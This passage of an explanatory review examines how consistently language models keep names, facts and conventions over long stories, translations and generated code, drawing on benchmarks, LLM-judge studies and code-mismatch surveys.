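The model recognised recent codes at least as well in the second half as in the first. It missed 7 of 120 repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But the second half also contained repeats of older codes, and the model missed 20 of 80 from 150 steps earlier and 8 of 80 from 300 steps earlier. False alarms rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes in the first half to 39 in 3,740 in the second. Distance alone is a poor explanation, because the model missed fewer repeats at 300 steps than at 150. Confusion among the growing number of codes may matter as much.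 Self-conditioning is not the whole explanation either, because the error rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with an error-free history. However, this comparison rests on five late errors per machine.

The counter was reliable only while nothing disturbed it. When Serval added a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs, while local processing showed no clear change. In another test, Serval added 10 to a single counter value in the model's own history at about step 100. All 20 runs continued from the wrong value, and none returned to the right one. When a reminder of the true value came before every message, all 20 runs were correct again within two steps.

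This need not contradict the counting model, in which 100 correct entries should outweigh one wrong entry. The language model can write each counter value by adding one to the previous value, whereas every earlier `user_id` is evidence for the next one. A slip in a name may therefore stay isolated, while an error in a quantity that the text carries forward, such as the money a character has left, is more likely to persist. Later amounts will then agree with the wrong one, so a reader may find only one contradiction even though every amount after it is wrong.

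### Exposure bias

An older explanation for why errors might multiply is exposure bias, a mismatch between training and generation. In basic training, a model predicts each token of a human-written text from the human-written tokens before it. When it generates text, the earlier tokens are its own and may contain kinds of mistakes it never saw in training. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to papers from 2015 and 2016. Many researchers concluded from exposure bias that a generated text must get steadily worse.

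If so, a model should write much better after an opening written by a human than after one it wrote itself. He et al. tested this on a small model trained on Wikipedia. On five measures of quality and diversity, the human opening improved the continuation by less than 1%, and the gain hardly grew as the opening went from 20 to 60 tokens. The model even wrote fairly good text after an opening with its words shuffled.

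*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) came to the opposite conclusion with GPT-2. If a model's average error per token on human text is ε, its total error over *T* tokens is *T*ε when errors do not accumulate and at most *T*²ε when they do. The paper found that the total grew faster than linearly with length, and describes the growth as nearly quadratic. But in texts of up to 512 tokens, the total was only about 1.6 times *T*ε when the model always chose the most likely token and 1.4 times with ordinary sampling, compared with a worst case of 512 times at 512 tokens. Both experiments used small models that predate current training methods. As Sinha and colleagues note, researchers proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy as early as 2015, because it trains a model on its own outputs.

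*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent test on continuous text, in which GPT-4o wrote biographies and the researchers checked each fact. After a false statement, the next one was slightly more likely to be false (a correlation of about 0.1), but there was no clear effect on later statements. The researchers then falsified the first sentence, for example by changing a date of birth, and let the model continue. In the rest of the text, 91.2% of facts were correct, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence. Longer biographies contained a higher share of errors, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to the model running out of facts it could state reliably.

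This is strong evidence against the idea that any error makes all later text worse. It is weaker evidence about conventions, because an actor's date of birth has little bearing on the film titles that follow. The test also checked each fact against outside sources rather than the rest of the text, so an age that matched the false date of birth would have counted as another error, despite being consistent. Together, these studies suggest that self-conditioning is strongest where later text repeats or builds on an earlier choice.

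### Where the independent-error calculation fails

The formula (1 − *e*)^*N* assumes that every use of a name carries the same risk and that slips are independent. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that both assumptions fail for text in general. They cite evidence that only 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, and expect the number of such tokens to grow more slowly than the text. They offer no new measurements. This slower growth also matters less for a convention, because *N* counts only the uses of a name, and a name that appears once in every 256 tokens adds opportunities for error at a constant rate.

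For *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) sent about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with tasks such as reversing a list or adding long numbers. The independent-error formula fitted the results poorly. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short tasks and then fell steeply as length increased. They attribute this pattern to small, correlated errors in attention that build up until they cross a threshold. In a simple case of their formula, accuracy at length *c* is 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)), where *r* is a noise rate. With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. An independent-error formula that agrees at 100 would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. A test on short outputs could therefore lead to a large overestimate of accuracy on long ones. The new formula fitted most of the tasks but failed completely for ordinary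 addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the tasks involved a convention that the model had chosen itself.

The counting model breaks the same two assumptions in a different way. Each correct use lowers the risk and each slip raises it, and on average the two effects cancel. Between the 11th and the 500th use, the expected number of slips is 4.9, the same as with a constant risk of about 1%. But 67% of programs would have no slips in that stretch, compared with less than 1% if slips were independent. The other third would average about 15 each. In the earlier calculation, self-conditioning raised the expected number of slips because the risk stayed constant until the first slip instead of falling with each correct use.

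The expected number of breaks is still *N* × *e* if *e* is the average risk over all uses. But *e* no longer determines the share of outputs without breaks, so testers have to count those outputs directly.

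## Contradictions in long stories and documents

Counting contradictions in long texts takes people many hours, so researchers usually leave it to a language model. *Lost in Stories*, by Li and colleagues, introduces ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They took stories and writing requests from seven public collections and had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, turn them into the prompts. Of these, 751 contain only a premise, such as a dog that has to give up table scraps for a strict diet. The others supply an opening to continue (432), an outline to expand (422), or a beginning and an ending to connect (395).

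o4-mini also checked the finished stories. Researchers call a language model in this role an LLM judge. It read each story once for each of five categories (timeline and plot, characterization, world-building, factual detail, and narrative style), picked out passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs, and quoted the evidence for every contradiction it reported. In a test with planted errors it found only 55% of them, so its counts are probably too low.

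### Errors per 10,000 words

A longer story has more room for errors, so the benchmark measures error density. For a story with *e* reported errors and *w* words, this is

*e* / (*w* / 10,000)

Two errors in 8,000 words therefore give a density of 2.5. A model's score is the average density of its stories. The table shows some of the best results and two systems, SuperWriter and DOME, that write a story in several stages. The last column, calculated from the published averages, is each system's total errors divided by its total words.

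| System | Average density | Average length in words | All errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.41 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 6,237 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 3,724 | 0.40 |
| SuperWriter | 0.674 | 6,036 | 0.63 |
| DOME | 1.033 | 8,399 | 1.00 |

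GPT-5 was clearly the most consistent. The judge reported an average of 0.09 errors per story, so at most 9% of its stories contained an error that the judge noticed. Among the models around 0.5, the order depends on the averaging method. A single error counts as 10 per 10,000 words in a 1,000-word story but only 1 in a 10,000-word story, so a few short, faulty stories can greatly raise a model's average error density. In the last column, GLM-4.6 moves ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although its stories were only a little over half as long.

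Short stories can also make a model look more consistent than it is, because a text that ends early has little chance to contradict itself. GPT-4o wrote 1,241 words on average, about an eighth of the requested length, and scored 0.711. *ConWriter* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, therefore considers density together with length.

More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors and nearly two-thirds of GPT-5's were about factual details, such as eye colours, names and numbers. Most of the rest were about time and plot. In two Qwen models, the passages with errors had higher entropy than the text as a whole.

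Most models made more errors when they started from a bare premise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an error density of 0.67 on those prompts and 0.39 to 0.50 on the other three kinds. This is probably because a model with only a premise has to invent more names, dates and rules, and then stay consistent with them. GPT-5 was an exception, with its highest density, 0.19, on stories whose beginning and ending were already fixed.

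### Newer models and a different judge

These models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) gave two newer models 100 of the prompts and asked for a 10,000-word story for each, written in a single call. Using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, they found 8.0 contradictions per 10,000 words for GPT-5.6 Luna and 9.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. According to Wan and Chen, the code released with ConStory-Bench counts each error subtype at most once per story, so three wrong ages count as one error. Counted that way, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's figure is 6.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna's is 5.4, which is still almost 50 times GPT-5's score.

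Models are very unlikely to have become that much worse. The number of reports depends heavily on the judge and its instructions. In one run on 20 stories, Wan and Chen told the judge to report only errors that appeared after a marker in the text, but left the marker out. In another, they put the marker before the first chapter, and the judge reported nearly three times as many contradictions. They checked the reports by hand and found that about the same share were right in both runs, but the judge had gone from finding about 38% of the confirmed errors to about 91%. So a judge can miss most of the real errors in a 10,000-word story because of a fault in its prompt.

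The newer judge also overcounts. When Wan and Chen planted one contradiction in a story, the judge reported it under about four subtypes on average. It also reported a quarter of the harmless control pairs as contradictions of the type under test. If it splits natural errors the same way, eight reports would amount to about two separate contradictions.

Human readers confirm far fewer errors. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) reports a check of 36 stories that three writing systems produced from 12 of the benchmark's prompts. The readers confirmed five error subtypes across the 36 stories, or 0.10 to 0.29 per 10,000 words depending on the system. An automatic judge flagged eight, and the readers confirmed four of them. But people miss many errors in texts of this length. In the planted-error test by Li and colleagues, professional web novelists found fewer than a fifth of the errors.

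Estimates for stories of about 10,000 words run from roughly 0.1 to 9 errors per 10,000 words, and most of that spread probably comes from differences in how errors are counted. The figures are useful for comparing systems scored by the same judge, but a publisher can't use them to predict how many contradictions a manuscript will contain.

Comparisons under the same judge do agree on some points. DOME also did worse than a single call in Wan and Chen's study, with 11.4 reports against 8.0 on GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.8 against 9.3 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though only on 20 prompts. Both methods used the same underlying model here, so a weaker model can't explain DOME's result, and writing in stages does not by itself make a story more consistent.

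The two models also made similar kinds of errors. Errors in factual details and timelines made up 71% of the reports for GPT-5.6 Luna's single-call stories and 65% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. Contradictory numbers were the most common subtype for both, at about 1.6 per 10,000 words. Broken conventions (confused names and shifts of perspective or style) were much rarer, making up 5% of the reports for GPT-5.6 Luna and 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

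The judge flagged confused names only 0.4 to 0.5 times per 10,000 words, although the main characters' names may appear hundreds of times in a story of that length. An age or the length of a journey may appear only two or three times. The risk per use must therefore be far lower for names than for such details, which fits the earlier argument that a detail stated once can lose its influence, unlike a name in constant use.

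### Does the error rate rise with length?

Li and colleagues found that the number of errors grows roughly in proportion to a story's length, which fits a constant rate per word. The correlation between length and errors was 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

If the error rate rose in proportion to the distance from the start, doubling the length would quadruple the number of errors instead of doubling it. So if the number of errors grows linearly with length, that is evidence against a rising rate.

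The correlations don't show whether errors grow linearly with length. If lengths are spread evenly from zero up to some maximum, the correlation between length and its square is 0.97, so even errors that grew with the square of the length could produce a value like DeepSeek's. A correlation also measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is, so Claude's lower value doesn't mean that its errors grow more slowly.

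The value of 0.973 is probably a correlation between the averages the paper plots for groups of stories of similar length. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp made only 0.15 errors per story, so chance would make the correlation across individual stories far lower. The stories were also written from different prompts, and a model may write more when a plot is more complicated.

A better test would compare equal stretches of text at different distances from the start. Wan and Chen came close to this after finding that a judge loses track when reading a whole novel. In stories by an early version of their writing system, the judge reported 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. The text was five times as long at 100,000 words as at 20,000, but the judge reported only 2.5 times as many contradictions. A naive reading of these figures would be that the system became more consistent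 as it went on.

Wan and Chen therefore asked the judge to report only contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words, using all the earlier text as evidence. To test whether the judge could still find the earlier passage, they planted 120 explicit contradictions, some with about 100,000 words between the two halves. It reported 119 of them in the right category. A weaker judge had found 93% when the halves were 10,000 to 20,000 words apart, but only 53% when they were 50,000 to 100,000 words apart. Planted contradictions are easier to notice than most natural ones, so the stronger judge may still miss subtle contradictions between distant passages.

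They applied this method to a simple system that writes one chapter at a time from an outline and a running summary of the story. The table leaves out abandoned plot elements, because the judge looked for those in the whole story and not only at the end.

| Story length in words | GPT-5.6 Luna, reports per 10,000 words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reports per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
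| 20,000 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| 50,000 | 7.4 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 7.4 | 10.6 |

The jump between 10,000 and 20,000 words comes partly from measuring only the last 10,000 words of each story. In the shortest stories, those words are the whole story, including the opening chapters, where there is little earlier text to contradict. From 20,000 words on, the contradiction rate hardly changes, even though the amount of earlier text that a new sentence could contradict grows about ninefold.

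This is the best evidence here that errors per word stay roughly constant in long fiction, but it does not directly apply to single-pass outputs. The system's earlier chapters are never in its context, so the context grows much more slowly than the story and attention dilution is less likely to cause errors. Its errors may come mostly from details left out of the summary. In a single pass of 100,000 words, the whole text would be in the context, which could reduce or increase errors. Wan and Chen did not test that, because models have trouble reaching even a tenth of that length. When they asked for 10,000 words in one call, only 21% of first attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% by GPT-5.6 Luna came within 20% of the target.

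### Where in a story contradictions appear

According to Li and colleagues, errors mostly appear between 40% and 60% of the way through a story. They base this on averages for seven of the 19 subtypes. For each error, they recorded the positions of the original fact and the contradiction, and the distance between them, as percentages of the story's length.

| Subtype | Average position of fact | Average position of contradiction | Average gap |
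|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and seasons | 22.6% | 48.9% | 29.7% |
| Rules of the world | 23.7% | 39.4% | 23.4% |
| Numbers | 23.4% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Geography | 20.4% | 39.2% | 31.0% |
| Names | 21.6% | 34.4% | 23.3% |
| Characters' memories | 21.8% | 38.2% | 25.4% |
| Narrative perspective | 13.7% | 12.2% | 4.7% |

Only two of the seven average positions for contradictions fall between 40% and 60%. Even an average near the middle would not show that errors cluster there, since errors spread evenly from start to end also have an average position of 50%.

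A contradiction involves two passages, so a fairer baseline is a pair of points chosen at random. On average, the earlier point lies 33% of the way through the text and the later one 67%, with a gap of 33%. Compared with that baseline, the reported contradictions come early and lie fairly close to the facts they contradict.

The "fact" and "contradiction" labels in the table don't always match the order of the passages. For geography, the two average positions are 18.8 points apart but the average gap is 31.0 points, which is possible only if the "contradiction" sometimes comes before the "fact". The average position of the later passage is the average midpoint plus half the average gap, which for geography is 29.8% + 15.5%, or about 45%. Across the six subtypes other than perspective, the average position of the later passage ranges from 40% to 51% of the way through, and that of the earlier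 passage from 14% to 21%.

So the contradiction does come roughly in the middle of the story on average, but that is still well short of 67%. The gap is only partly due to facts appearing early, which they tend to do because stories introduce most of their characters and places near the beginning. If the fact appears at 20% and the contradiction is equally likely anywhere after it, the contradiction should still come at 60% on average.

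Models may really make fewer errors late in a story, for instance because each correct mention of a fact makes the next mention more likely to be correct. Contradictions may also tend to appear soon after the fact they contradict, as shifts of perspective clearly do. Or the judge may overlook late errors, for example if it works through the story from the beginning and stops after listing a few contradictions. Wan and Chen's results show that judges fail to report many errors, but not whether those errors come late, and the planted-error test of o4-mini gives no results by position.

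The averages also hide differences between models. In GPT-5's stories, contradictions about dates and seasons came on average 91% of the way through. But the judge reported only about 180 errors of all kinds in those stories, so the 91% figure may be based on only a few cases.

Checking a story one step at a time avoids the problem of judges stopping early. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Stories Evolve* with WSE-bench, a test in which a model tells an interactive story of up to 20 steps. At each step, a fixed schedule selects the player's next action, and the model continues the story with the full earlier narrative in its context. Three judges then decide by majority whether the new step contradicts anything before it. To count as a contradiction, a claim must conflict with an earlier fact about the same thing at the same time, and no event in the text may explain the change.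 On a sample of 120 stories, the majority verdict agreed with human readers in about 86% of cases.

The benchmark's consistency score is the estimated percentage of stories still free of contradictions, averaged over the 20 steps. GPT-5.6-sol scored highest, at 99.0. If the risk were the same at every step, about 2% of its stories would contain a contradiction by step 20. Across the six leading models in the study, the judges found a contradiction in about 15% of stories.

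In those six models, 56.1% of first contradictions came after step 10, in the second half of the story. If the risk per step were constant, slightly less than half would come that late, because fewer stories would still be free of contradictions. The risk must therefore have risen somewhat. The true rise was probably larger than this figure suggests, because some stories broke off early for technical reasons, which left fewer to fail in the later steps. In a group of six Qwen models, most of them small and older, only 36.9% of first contradictions came after step 10, but far more of their stories had broken off by then.

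Chen and colleagues also recorded which text each contradiction conflicted with. In the leading models, conflicts about a character's identity came early, typically at step 7. Where the judges could trace the source of these conflicts, it was almost always the description of the world that the model received at the start. Conflicts about facts of the world typically came at step 13 and mostly contradicted the model's own earlier narrative. This may be because the model keeps adding facts of its own, so there are more of them to contradict at each later step.

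Interactive stories differ from stories written in a single pass because the player's actions keep changing the plot. Many of the tested setups also used several copies of the model to propose actions or plan scenes. Even so, this result and the low baseline in ConStory-Bench are both evidence against the idea that the middle of a story is especially prone to errors. A reviewer who read only the middle would probably miss many errors near the end.

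### Human-written stories

Human authors contradict themselves too. Dr Watson's old war wound, an example used by the philosopher David Lewis, is in different places in different Sherlock Holmes stories. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) compares people with models by running the same automatic detector on old tales and on models' versions of them. The detector used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for plot holes and then, in a separate step, to check its own findings.

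When models retold 207 classic tales in a modern setting, the detector flagged 14% of the originals and between 27% and 53% of the retellings, depending on the model. When models summarised 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words, it flagged 31% of the originals and at least 45% of the summaries.

On a test set in which half the tales had a planted error, the detector was right 74% of the time, about as often as English students. The other half of the set was the same 207 originals, labelled as free of errors, so by those labels all of the 14% were false alarms. The detector was less accurate on longer tales, and the tales chosen for summarising were probably longer, so many of the 31% may be false alarms too.

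The higher rates for the models' texts are harder to dismiss, because both sets of texts were checked with the same detector. But some of the errors Ahuja and colleagues describe differ from drift. In one tale, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, its brothers wake it, and it chases the prince. A summary left out the waking, so the dragon chased the prince when it should have been asleep. A modern retelling kept a talking horse, and none of the characters found it strange. Both errors came from converting an existing story, whereas a model that writes a new story has to keep track of what it has made up.

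The comparison also favours the human stories, because classic tales have passed through many tellings and editions, whereas the models' texts were first drafts. The models are old (GPT-4o-mini did worst at retelling), and most of the texts were around 1,000 words long. The study supports the view that models of that generation introduced more contradictions than polished human tales contain. It can't show how a current model's 100,000-word draft would compare with a novelist's first draft of the same length.

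### Terminology in translated documents

Technical documents depend on conventions more than stories do, because readers assume that a new term means a new thing. In a French software manual, for example, "dossier" and "répertoire" are both acceptable translations of "directory", just as `user_id` and `userId` are both acceptable names. But if the first chapter uses one translation and the ninth uses the other, a reader may look for two different things on the screen.

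*TermJudge* (2026), a method for checking English–French translations, uses an LLM judge to assess first whether a term is correct and then, separately, whether it fits the way the rest of the document translates the same concept. This needs no reference translation because the evidence is in the document itself.

The method also allows a term to vary for a good reason. A translator may expand the term at first mention for clarity, or use another word because the usual one already occurs in the same sentence. A change without such a reason counts as an inconsistency. This is close to the test for deliberate changes described earlier.

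*Loong* (2026), a system that translates long documents, uses a simpler measure. An LLM judge scores the whole translation from 0 to 100 for terminology, with a high score if the same concept has the same term throughout. A translator who varies a word for style could therefore do well under *TermJudge*'s rules and badly under *Loong*'s, so error rates from the two would not be comparable.

*TermJudge* compares each translation of a term with the document's dominant one, which may not be the first. If a model writes "dossier" three times in the first chapter and "répertoire" 200 times afterwards, *TermJudge* counts the three early uses as inconsistent. This is sensible for an editor, since changing three words is less work than changing 200. But the count does not show how often the model departed from its own earlier choice, which in this example happened once.

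Keeping a convention is also easier in translation than in free writing. Each time "directory" appears in the English text, it gives the model a cue that closely matches the earlier places where the model translated the word. A model writing a technical report from scratch has no such cue that, for example, the second chapter gave all distances in kilometres. Low error rates for terms in translation would therefore be weak evidence that a model keeps units or notation consistent in such a report.

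## Inconsistent names and interfaces in generated code

A reader who meets "dossier" in one chapter and "répertoire" in another can usually work out that both mean a directory. A computer can't do this with the names in a program, though some inconsistencies do no harm when the program runs. Here are two functions from a Python program:

```python
def get_user(user_id):
    return users[user_id]

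def deleteUser(userId):
    del users[userId]
```

The program runs despite its mixed style because each function uses one spelling internally. But people who work on it later have to remember which functions have underscores in their names.

A mismatched interface is more serious. An interface is the set of names and signatures through which one part of a program uses another. A function's signature is its name and the inputs it takes.

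```python
def create_session(user_id, minutes):
    sessions[user_id] = minutes

create_session(userId=7, minutes=30)
```

Python stops with an error at the last line, because the function has no input named `userId`. If the last line were `create_session(30, 7)`, with the inputs in the wrong order, the program would run and give user 30 a session of seven minutes.

A program can also depart from an outside style guide and still be consistent:

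```python
def getUser(userId):
    return users[userId]

def deleteUser(userId):
    del users[userId]
```

PEP 8, the official style guide for Python, recommends lowercase names with underscores, such as `get_user` and `user_id`. If the user asked for PEP 8 and the model uses `getUser` and `userId` throughout, the code violates the instruction but is consistent with itself.

Counting style violations is a poor way to measure inconsistency because automatic style checkers compare names with a guide, not with each other. A checker set to PEP 8 would flag two names in the program with mixed style and four in the consistent one. It also wouldn't flag a program that uses `user_id` in one file and `account_id` in another for the same thing.

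### Mismatches that ordinary checks miss

Mothukuri and Parizi looked for mismatches in 336 pieces of generated code. They took 60 tasks from the history of ten open-source projects and gave them to GPT-4o (192 outputs) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (144 outputs). They then mapped the old and new code together, including which file imports which and which fields each data record has, and searched the maps for broken connections.

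They found 67 of these structural failures. Type checkers, which check whether a program's parts fit together before it runs, caught two, both in functions that could end without returning the required value. The projects' tests and security scanners caught none, so the other 65 passed every check. The running example suggests how this can happen. A Python server and a JavaScript page exchange data as text, and each language's type checker examines only the code in that language. A test finds the clash between `user_id` and `userId` only if it runs both sides together.

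The table gives the counts by type. The last column comes from a separate survey of public projects written largely or wholly by AI.

| Type of failure | 336 test outputs | 43 AI-generated projects |
|---|---|---|
| Missing files, record fields or return values | 29 | 270 |
| Cross-file contract violations | 18 | 5 |
| Settings the project never declares | 12 | 148 |
| Packages that are undeclared or do not exist | 3 | 474 |
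| Faulty calls to the project's own functions | 3 | 177 |
| Imported names that do not exist | 2 | 62 |
| Faulty control flow, such as endless loops | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 67 | 1,152 |

The clash between `user_id` and `userId` would be a cross-file contract violation, in which two files disagree about something they both rely on. But the category also covers three faults in the code that filters requests and checks permissions, and the published counts don't separate them. Reading a missing field can also fall under the largest category. The number of misspelled fields could therefore be well below 18 or somewhat above it.

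All 18 contract violations came from GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 22 of the 29 failures in the largest category. Yet the share of outputs with at least one failure was similar, at 13.0% for GPT-4o and 11.8% for Claude. Because these two models, both from 2024, differed so much in the kinds of mistakes they made, the breakdown is a poor guide to how current models fail.

The failures were clustered in 42 outputs, whereas about 61 would have contained at least one failure if every output had carried the same independent risk. Part of the clustering probably comes from the tasks, since each model attempted the same task several times with different prompts. Tasks that cut across settings, routing and data definitions led to about 45 failures per 100 outputs, compared with 16 for tasks in a single file and 13 for other tasks that involved several files. So the number of files matters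 less than how many parts of the project have to be consistent with each other.

Showing the models more of the existing code did not eliminate the failures. There were 8 failures per 100 outputs with only a task description, 33 with ten files chosen for their similarity to the task, and 25 with the files that were actually relevant. These groups are not fully comparable, because 24 of the tasks ran only with the shorter prompts and only on GPT-4o. Still, GPT-4o produced four contract violations in 36 outputs even when it had the relevant files, so missing information can't explain all failures of this kind. The failure rates may be higher with more context because a model that sees more of a project writes code that connects to more of it, which creates more opportunities for a mismatch.

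The study has several weaknesses as a measure of self-inconsistency. Every task was a change to an existing project, so many of the failures are mismatches with code that people had written. When the prompt contained only the task description, the model had no access to that code. The detectors for faulty calls and missing imports also skip references between files that the model wrote in the same output. This avoids false alarms but excludes the references where self-inconsistency would appear.

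Some of the failures may also be false alarms. Mothukuri and Parizi confirmed all 20 findings in the four smaller categories by hand. For the two largest categories, which contain 47 of the 67 failures, they repeatedly adjusted the detectors to remove false alarms but left an independent check to future work.

### Projects written largely by AI

The survey of 43 projects comes closer to measuring self-inconsistency, because most of the existing code in these projects is also AI-generated. The detectors reported 1,152 failures in 35 of the projects. Only five of these, less than half a percent, were cross-file contract violations.

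That low number may mean that models seldom make this mistake when they write both sides of an interface. But a wrong field name often has a visible effect, such as an empty profile page, so the developer or a coding agent may have fixed it before publishing the project. The detector also takes field names from formal data definitions, so it may miss mistakes in quickly built projects that don't have them.

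Other counts may be too high. The package detector treats the name a Python program imports as the package's name in the public registry, but the two sometimes differ. For example, a program that imports `yaml` needs the package `PyYAML`. Undeclared settings may not be real failures either. In one web application of 72 files, which passed strict type checking and a security scan, seven of the 11 reported failures were settings such as database access keys. Developers usually keep secret keys out of public projects, so some of these settings may exist on the author's own computer. The survey has no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI-generated projects have more of these failures than human-written ones.

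### Whole files and projects from newer models

In *PolyCodeEval*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer code. They removed the function bodies from one file in a working project and asked a model to write the complete file from a description and an outline. The complete files averaged about 900 lines. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote 150 files, with one call per file.

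With GPT-5.4, the project could still be built (turned into a runnable program) in 70.7% of cases and passed all the relevant tests in 55.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 73.3% and 57.3%. With GPT-5.4's files, only 51.1% of the C++ projects could be built, but those passed 99.5% of their tests on average. All the Python projects could be built, but they passed only 87.4% of their tests. Mismatched names could produce this pattern, because a call to a nonexistent function prevents a C++ program from being built but causes an error in Python only when the call runs. However, there were only 13 Python files, and many other kinds of error could have the same effect.

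Much of the trouble came from the rest of the project rather than from the file itself. When GPT-5.4 could read the other files through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share of projects that could be built rose to 88.0%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, brought no clear improvement. In a sample of its failures, Yang and colleagues found calls to undefined methods, confused input types and misread return values, but do not report how often each occurred.

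Yang and colleagues also asked the agents to write 58 whole projects from a list of requirements. With Claude Code, 74.1% of the projects could be built and 22.4% passed every test. When it also received a project skeleton that fixed the file layout and interfaces, only 62.1% could be built, although 31.0% passed every test. They attribute the fall to the difficulty of conforming to a fixed structure. If so, agents find it harder to match interfaces someone else chose than to stay consistent with their own. The fall is only seven projects, though, and agents can correct their files as they go, unlike a model writing in a single pass.

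### What studies of naming have counted

*Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) measures several flaws, including "inconsistent naming". Four models released between 2021 and 2023 each solved 1,000 small Java tasks. The generated solutions averaged 0.044 naming violations each, 11 times the average of 0.004 in solutions by textbook authors and professional programmers.

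Every violation counted in this rate broke the same style-checker rule, which restricts runs of capital letters in names such as `parseHTTPURL`. Despite its label, the rate does not measure self-inconsistency, because a program that writes all its abbreviations in capitals is consistent but breaks the rule each time. Only 68 of the 1,000 tasks needed more than one class (a unit that groups related data and functions), so most solutions had few separate parts that could disagree.

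The measured rate of naming violations can depend heavily on the rules used. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) analysed code from real conversations with ChatGPT models ranging from GPT-3.5 to o1. In 83.4% of the Python snippets from first replies, at least one name broke the default rules of Pylint, a common style checker. In the Java study, at most 4.4% of solutions contained a naming violation. ChatGPT's naming is unlikely to be that much worse in Python. Pylint's defaults are strict about short scripts. For example, Pylint treats many variables outside functions as constants and requires their names to be in capitals.

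Zhong and colleagues also counted undefined variables, which are closer to a real mismatch. If a program sets `user_id` and then reads `userId`, the checker reports `userId` as undefined. It found undefined variables in 30.8% of the Python snippets from first replies. In conversations that stayed with the same program for at least five turns, the share rose from 23.5% at the first turn to 32.8% at the fifth. But a snippet may also use a variable that the user's own code defines, or one that the model never defined under any name, so these figures are at best a rough upper limit on how many snippets contain a misspelled variable.

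Newer models seem to follow style guides well. According to *SWE-CI* (2026), models' correct solutions to programming problems tended to beat human solutions on Pylint's score, which covers naming rules and line length, but to do worse on a measure of maintainability. Pylint's score is little help in judging choices that the style guide leaves open, such as whether to write `user_id` or `account_id`.

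The GitHub study described earlier, *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, found longer function names in projects whose record of changes mentioned a tool such as Claude or Copilot (16.0 characters on average in Python, compared with 13.7). It also found that the average difference in naming style between two Python projects fell by about 20% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

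Like the differences in style, these associations don't show that language models were the cause. *code_transformed* (2025) found that models use names with underscores more than human authors do, and that such names are becoming more common on GitHub. But it also found that some of the naming trends it tracked began before language models were widely used.

Neither study measures consistency within a program. The 80% of names with underscores mentioned earlier could come from projects that all mix styles or from projects that mostly use only one. One-word names such as `run` count towards the other 20%, although they fit either style.

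### Drift within a single file

Few studies directly measure naming or format drift within one long generated file. One of the closest, *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), sorts the problems in 378 real coding conversations into nine types. Two of these, signature mismatch and cross-turn inconsistency, are conflicts with the model's own earlier replies. A draft of the scheme also had a type for contradictions within a single reply, but the final version does not.

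To study this directly, researchers would have to go through a long file in order, identify every name that refers to the same thing, and record each departure from the first choice. They could not rely on spelling alone, because `user_id` and `account_id` may mean the same thing, while `user_id` and `userId` may both be correct if the program converts one into the other. Format is easier to check, since a program can test whether every date in a file has the same layout. Until someone measures these departures in files of different lengths, the error rate *e* in the earlier calculations remains an assumption for code.

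### Which of two conventions an agent follows

Experiments with coding agents offer indirect evidence, because researchers can give a model two conflicting conventions and see which it follows. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four agents add a function to a small Python web application. They tested six pairs of equally valid choices, such as `project_id` and `projectId`.

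When the application contained no relevant examples, all four agents preferred the same option in each pair. When every relevant existing file used the other option, the agents followed the files in 359 of 360 trials. The prompt included an instruction to follow the existing code's conventions, which probably helped, but it did not specify the convention. So agents can reliably set aside a habit from training when the existing code is consistent and they have a reason to look at it.

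The result was different when the existing files disagreed. The new function dealt with tasks, and the application had three files for tasks and three for projects. The agents adopted the less common option in 347 of 360 trials when only the task files used it, but in only 13 of 360 when only the project files did. Under the counting model from earlier, which treats every use of a name as equal evidence, both results would be near one half. In one test, moving a single example from one task file to another changed adoption from 0% to 100%. A slip in a closely related file may therefore influence the next file more than many correct uses elsewhere.

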